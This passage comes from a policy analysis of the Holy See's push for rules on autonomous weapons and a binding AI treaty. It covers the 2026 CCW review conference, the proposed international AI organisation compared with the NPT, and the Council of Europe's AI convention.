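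American policy had never required a person to approve every attack. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders considerable freedom. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the armed forces a memo on AI. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) describes the memo's policy as one of acceleration, including the development of autonomous weapons. Pacho requested nearly the opposite the following month.

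Opponents of a treaty often argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already apply to every weapon, so a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is illegal to use, and one that can may need no special rule. The Holy See replies in its position paper that applying those laws takes human virtues that no machine has, but a government can answer that its commanders will apply them. A more practical reply is that existing law does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search, over how large an area, or whether it may target people at all. Two armies could follow very different practices and both claim to be acting legally. A treaty could settle these questions even for governments that reject the Holy See's view of machines.

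States also fear that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would outlaw equipment they have used for decades, since land mines, missile defences and drones that merely steer themselves all work partly without human action. Balestrero addressed this objection in August 2024 by supporting the expert group chair's plan to examine what the weapons do. States would identify the systems that are wholly or partly incompatible with the laws of war, and then set prohibitions and restrictions to match. This is sensible, because negotiators can agree on how to treat a particular function without agreeing on what autonomy is. Balestrero also admitted that the draft's terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" needed more clarity, so the objection justified further drafting, though not a refusal to negotiate.

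Verification is harder, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval for each attack today might select its own targets after a software update, and an inspector who examined it might see no difference. Pacho urged the Conference on Disarmament to look for ways to verify how states use new weapons, which suggests that the Holy See does not think it has a solution yet. Its moratorium would be even harder to check than a ban on use, because programmers can develop targeting software in any office. Still, states have accepted rules without inspections before, including the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which gives governments a clear standard by which to condemn anyone who uses such a weapon.

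Some governments also fear that rivals would ignore a treaty. Tomasi argued that any advantage would be temporary, and the Holy See's diplomats have since put more weight on the dangers of an arms race. Jurkovič warned in 2018 of growing inequality and instability, and Gallagher warned in 2025 of miscalculation. This argument is strongest for nuclear command, where one side's false alarm endangers everybody. It is weaker for a country under invasion, which faces a more immediate danger than an arms race and may badly need drones that keep working after the enemy has jammed their radio links.

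### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the CCW's Seventh Review Conference the clearest path to negotiations on a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before it opened, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the conference week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 parties.

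They did not get their negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the draft mandate through the week:

- At the start, states would "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
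- On Friday afternoon, the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.
- At about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The Holy See's paper bears Thursday's date, so it probably came too late to affect the bargaining much.

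Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in his article, but the details he gives are more damaging to Russia. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and on the last night it reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold says the American delegation weakened the text earlier in the week, but he doesn't name a particular word that it refused. ABC News also reports that activists accused both countries, and presents Russia as the main obstacle over the years.

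One state could do this because the CCW decides by consensus, not by vote. The chair proposes a text, and it passes only if no party objects, so a single opponent can block a text that 98 others support. The opponent can also wait while the others remove whatever it dislikes, since their alternative is no agreement. The Holy See could also have blocked the weakened mandate, but that would not have produced a stronger one.

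States therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 without settling whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. The mandate commits the parties to work on a text rather than just keep talking, but it includes neither the moratorium that Gallagher had been requesting since 2023 nor the ban that two popes had asked for. Russia or the United States can also use the consensus rule again in 2028.

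Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, but in a 2023 speech Gallagher urged governments to ratify it and also asked for rules on autonomous weapons. The Holy See would therefore probably support a strict treaty on autonomous weapons even if Russia and the United States stayed out. It would not bind those two countries, but it would stop its members from buying these weapons from them.

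## A binding treaty on AI and an international AI organisation

### What Francis asked for

In the eighth and last part of the Peace Message, Francis urges the world's nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". He wants rules for uses that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover, such as banks scoring borrowers and police tracking faces. He wants the treaty to prevent harmful practices and also to encourage good ones by giving individuals and groups room to try new approaches. He asks that debates about regulation take account of everyone with a stake in them, including the poor, the powerless and others who often have no voice in global decisions.

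The request is one sentence long and leaves most of the treaty's contents open. Francis doesn't define AI, and earlier in the message he remarks that scientists have no single definition of it. He doesn't say which acts the treaty should prohibit, who would inspect companies and laboratories, what penalty a state would face for breaking the rules, or which forum should host the negotiations. He does say that international organisations can help states reach agreements and enforce them, and a footnote refers to his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, where he favours international institutions that can impose sanctions. So he probably had more in mind than a declaration of principles. Popes normally leave the drafting to diplomats, but governments fight over these open points, as they did in Geneva over the word "negotiate".

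Francis gives his reasons for regulation earlier in the message. Algorithms can reproduce the prejudices of the societies their data come from, and their errors multiply easily because fewer people stand between the system and the person it judges. The more complex a system is, the harder it is to find out why it produced a given result, which helps its makers avoid responsibility. He also cites surveillance, disinformation, interference in elections and the accumulation of knowledge and wealth "in the hands of a few". He says that producers, the organisations that deploy the systems and governments should all bear clear legal responsibility for systems that steer people's choices.

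These are good reasons to regulate AI, but only some are reasons for a treaty. A country whose banks use a biased program can forbid it on its own. But disinformation crosses borders, and a small country has little power over a large company whose offices and servers are abroad. Francis accepts that states must regulate AI at home, and he bases the international case on AI's "global scale" without separating the problems that need a treaty from those that don't. At the G7 six months later, he spoke of shared ethical principles and did not repeat his request for a treaty.

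### Gallagher's organisation and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his General Assembly speech that September, Gallagher had also supported an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence, which would help states achieve the "fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses" and promote the common good. Industry figures and experts were suggesting various plans for a world AI body at the time, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. Zengarini reported that the Holy See had already proposed such an organisation in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT.

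Gallagher's phrase almost certainly comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In Article IV, reproduced in the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. They also have the right to take part in that exchange. The Holy See's 2021 proposal was even closer to the treaty, because it would "ensure the right of all States to participate". Gallagher kept the exchange but left out this right. Neither version includes equipment or materials, so a poor country could expect research papers from the organisation but not necessarily computers.

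Under Articles I to III of the NPT, the nuclear powers promise not to hand their weapons to anyone, the other members promise not to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those members do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. In return, the members without nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV.

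An organisation that only shared knowledge would have no such rules to apply. It might train engineers in Africa or publish methods for detecting crop disease, but a member could build a system to rank its citizens without breaking any promise. A treaty that restricts conduct makes certain acts unlawful for its members, whether or not they share knowledge. One institution can both share knowledge and apply such rules, as the IAEA does. Gallagher proposed an organisation that would only share knowledge, and in the same passage he asked for restrictions on autonomous weapons. Together, his requests look like the NPT's bargain without the inspectors. The omission is surprising because the Holy See, in a UN disarmament statement from late 2024, called strong verification "of paramount importance" and praised the IAEA's work.

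Sharing without restrictions is also risky. A program that learns to find tractors in satellite images can learn to find tanks, and Francis warned in the Peace Message that sophisticated weapons could end up in the wrong hands. The NPT's drafters recognised a similar problem, so they made the right to peaceful nuclear energy subject to the promises in Articles I and II. Gallagher's proposal has no such condition. However, exchanging knowledge would help address the concentration of knowledge that worried Francis, which a list of prohibitions would not.

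Gallagher's speech is also a little awkward on this point because he told the Assembly that UN reform should make existing bodies more efficient and should not begin by multiplying "structures or institutions". A new organisation would be consistent with this if no existing body could do the work, but he did not argue that.

### What the diplomats did with both requests

The proposal for an organisation reappeared in a different form in October 2024. Sister Raffaella Petrini, then secretary general of the office that governs Vatican City, spoke in New Delhi at a symposium of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. According to Vatican City State's *Vatican Delegation at the ITU Global Standard Symposium (GSS-24)* (2024), she recalled the Holy See's proposal for an "International Agency" that would develop "a normative and operational framework"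 for the peaceful use of AI. A normative framework contains rules, so this agency would serve part of the purpose of Francis's treaty. She mentioned the proposal in one sentence at the end of a short speech, which is weak evidence of a change in policy.

Gallagher does not seem to have asked for the organisation again, and he is not known to have called for a general AI treaty in any speech. In his September 2025 speech to the Security Council, published by the Holy See Mission, he made requests about weapons and called for a "human-centered approach", but he did not ask for a general treaty or an organisation. He called for "clear ethical guidelines and regulatory frameworks" at the General Assembly the same month, according to The Catholic Register's *World must recommit to peace, justice, truth, Vatican diplomat tells UN*. National laws could meet that request as well as a treaty could.

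Other Holy See diplomats were similarly vague about a treaty. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), delivered at the UN Disarmament Commission that April, cited the Peace Message in support of regulating new technology "in a preventative manner" but did not mention the treaty. In September 2024, Cardinal Parolin told a UN summit that the Holy See favoured a regulatory framework for AI ethics covering data protection, accountability, bias and employment, but he did not say that it should be a treaty (Holy See, 2024).

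The diplomats had quickly adopted the message's sentence on human oversight of weapons, which was partly their own. They were cautious about the pope's general treaty, most likely because it had no forum, whereas autonomous weapons already had a forum and dozens of governments in favour of an instrument.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding treaty on AI exists, and the Holy See helped to negotiate it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began studying the idea in 2019 and started drafting in 2022. According to the Council, the Holy See took part as an observer, along with the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, described the talks as under way around the time of the 2023 General Assembly. Francis's diplomats were therefore already involved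 in talks on a treaty when he called for one that December. He did not mention this treaty, perhaps because he wanted an agreement among all nations.

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention meets the pope's request on some points but falls well short on others.

| Point | Peace Message | Framework Convention |
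|---|---|---|
| Membership | The "global community of nations" | Open to states outside Europe; 21 signatories |
| Binding force | Binding | Binding for those that ratify, once in force |
| Development of AI | Included | Mostly left out until a system is available for use |
| Private companies | Included, since developers need rules | Each party chooses how to deal with them |
| Military uses | No exception | Does not apply to national defence |
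| Enforcement | Left open | Parties report to a conference of the parties |

The Council of Europe's convention (2024) also settles some questions Francis left open. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It bans no particular use but obliges each party to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. A person whose rights an AI system has violated should be able to get enough information to contest its decision and have somewhere to complain. That would help the asylum seeker or mortgage applicant Francis describes. The convention encourages good practice, as he wished, by asking governments to set up controlled environments where developers can test systems under supervision.

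The convention's rules for companies are weaker. A party must address the risks companies create, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Norway declared it would apply the principles to private actors, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reports that the assembly approved the draft unanimously but regretted this imbalance between public and private bodies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova attributes the convention's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it.

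The security exceptions do more damage to Francis's purpose. The convention leaves out defence altogether and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". A government could describe surveillance of its citizens as a security measure, and surveillance was one of the pope's reasons for wanting a treaty.

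The convention is not yet in force, so it binds nobody. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, according to a release on the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general. By late October 2026 only the EU, which is not a Council member, had ratified it. Albania had become the 21st signatory in June (Council of Europe, 2026).

Gallagher was in Strasbourg on the day the convention was adopted and spoke about it. In *Council of Europe*, the Italian Catholic news agency AgenSIR reported that he cited Francis on the need to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones. The Peace Message describes these as the aims of a worldwide treaty, and Gallagher applied them to a treaty that leaves out defence. He is not known to have come any closer to backing the pope's request.

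The Holy See can sign the convention because it took part in the drafting, but it has not done so and has given no publicly known reason. The text mentions gender equality, and in 2024 Parolin recorded reservations about the word "gender" in UN documents. That might explain why the Holy See has not signed, but this is only a guess, and a state can attach its own interpretation when it signs. Signing would change little about how anyone uses AI, but it would make it easier for the Holy See to ask other governments to accept binding rules.

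### Talks at the UN

UN members have so far avoided binding law in their general talks on AI. The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future, contains only political commitments. A year earlier, Gallagher had referred to the planned compact as a place for dialogue among "all actors". When Parolin took note of the finished documents, he expressed reservations about their language on reproductive health and gender but none about AI.

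The Assembly later created a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and effects, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI but have no mandate to draft a treaty. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Archbishop Balestrero said there that every critical choice by an automated system needs human oversight and that responsibility should be traceable from developers to deployers (de Carvalho, 2026, *Robust governance on AI is needed to ensure it serves humanity*). He also warned about the concentration of technology in a few powerful corporations. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI* quotes his assurance that he was not calling for "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake". Neither report mentions a treaty. Pope Leo's language a year earlier was similarly open, asking for "coordinated local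 and global governance of AI" in a message that Light of Truth quotes.

### Is one treaty for all AI realistic?

Francis's account of AI suggests that the treaty he proposes is too broad. He calls AI "a galaxy of different realities", and a rule suited to a missile makes no sense for a translation program. A rule vague enough to cover both would barely restrict either. Negotiators can instead agree on a short general treaty first and then add a protocol for each problem. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works this way, with separate protocols on mines and blinding lasers, and the Council of Europe's convention also allows for further instruments. This is the best design available for the pope's treaty, though it leaves the hardest bargaining to protocols that states may never finish.

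Treaties are also slow. The Council of Europe's member governments mostly share a view of human rights, yet seven years after the Council began its work, its convention has one of the five ratifications it needs. Talks among all nations are unlikely to go faster. The Holy See (2026) itself told the UN in June that the gap between the technology and the norms for it is widening. A treaty can avoid some of this problem if it includes only duties that do not depend on the technology, such as telling people why a program refused them asylum, and lets a permanent body revise the technical standards. The ITU has maintained communications standards through major technical changes, and Parolin (2025), in *Message of the Holy Father*, congratulated it on its 160th anniversary. An agency like the one Petrini described could do the same for AI, which is a better reason to create it than the exchange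 of information.

The objection about the leading AI powers is the most serious. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. In *The first international treaty on AI governance*, Paul Meyer (2024) expected international cooperation on governing AI to "remain elusive" even as countries began signing that treaty. Inspection would also be difficult because anyone can copy software, unlike the uranium that IAEA inspectors account for. Inspectors could perhaps count the specialised chips in large data centres, which would help with the most powerful systems but not with a biased mortgage program that runs on an ordinary server.

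Governments that control access to large markets have some power over companies from countries that stay out of a treaty. The EU's declaration under the convention covers private actors that sell or use AI systems in the EU, so an American or Chinese company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. Enough countries acting together could protect people from many of the commercial abuses Francis listed without waiting for the American or Chinese government. But they could not use market access to influence what either government builds for its own army or intelligence services.
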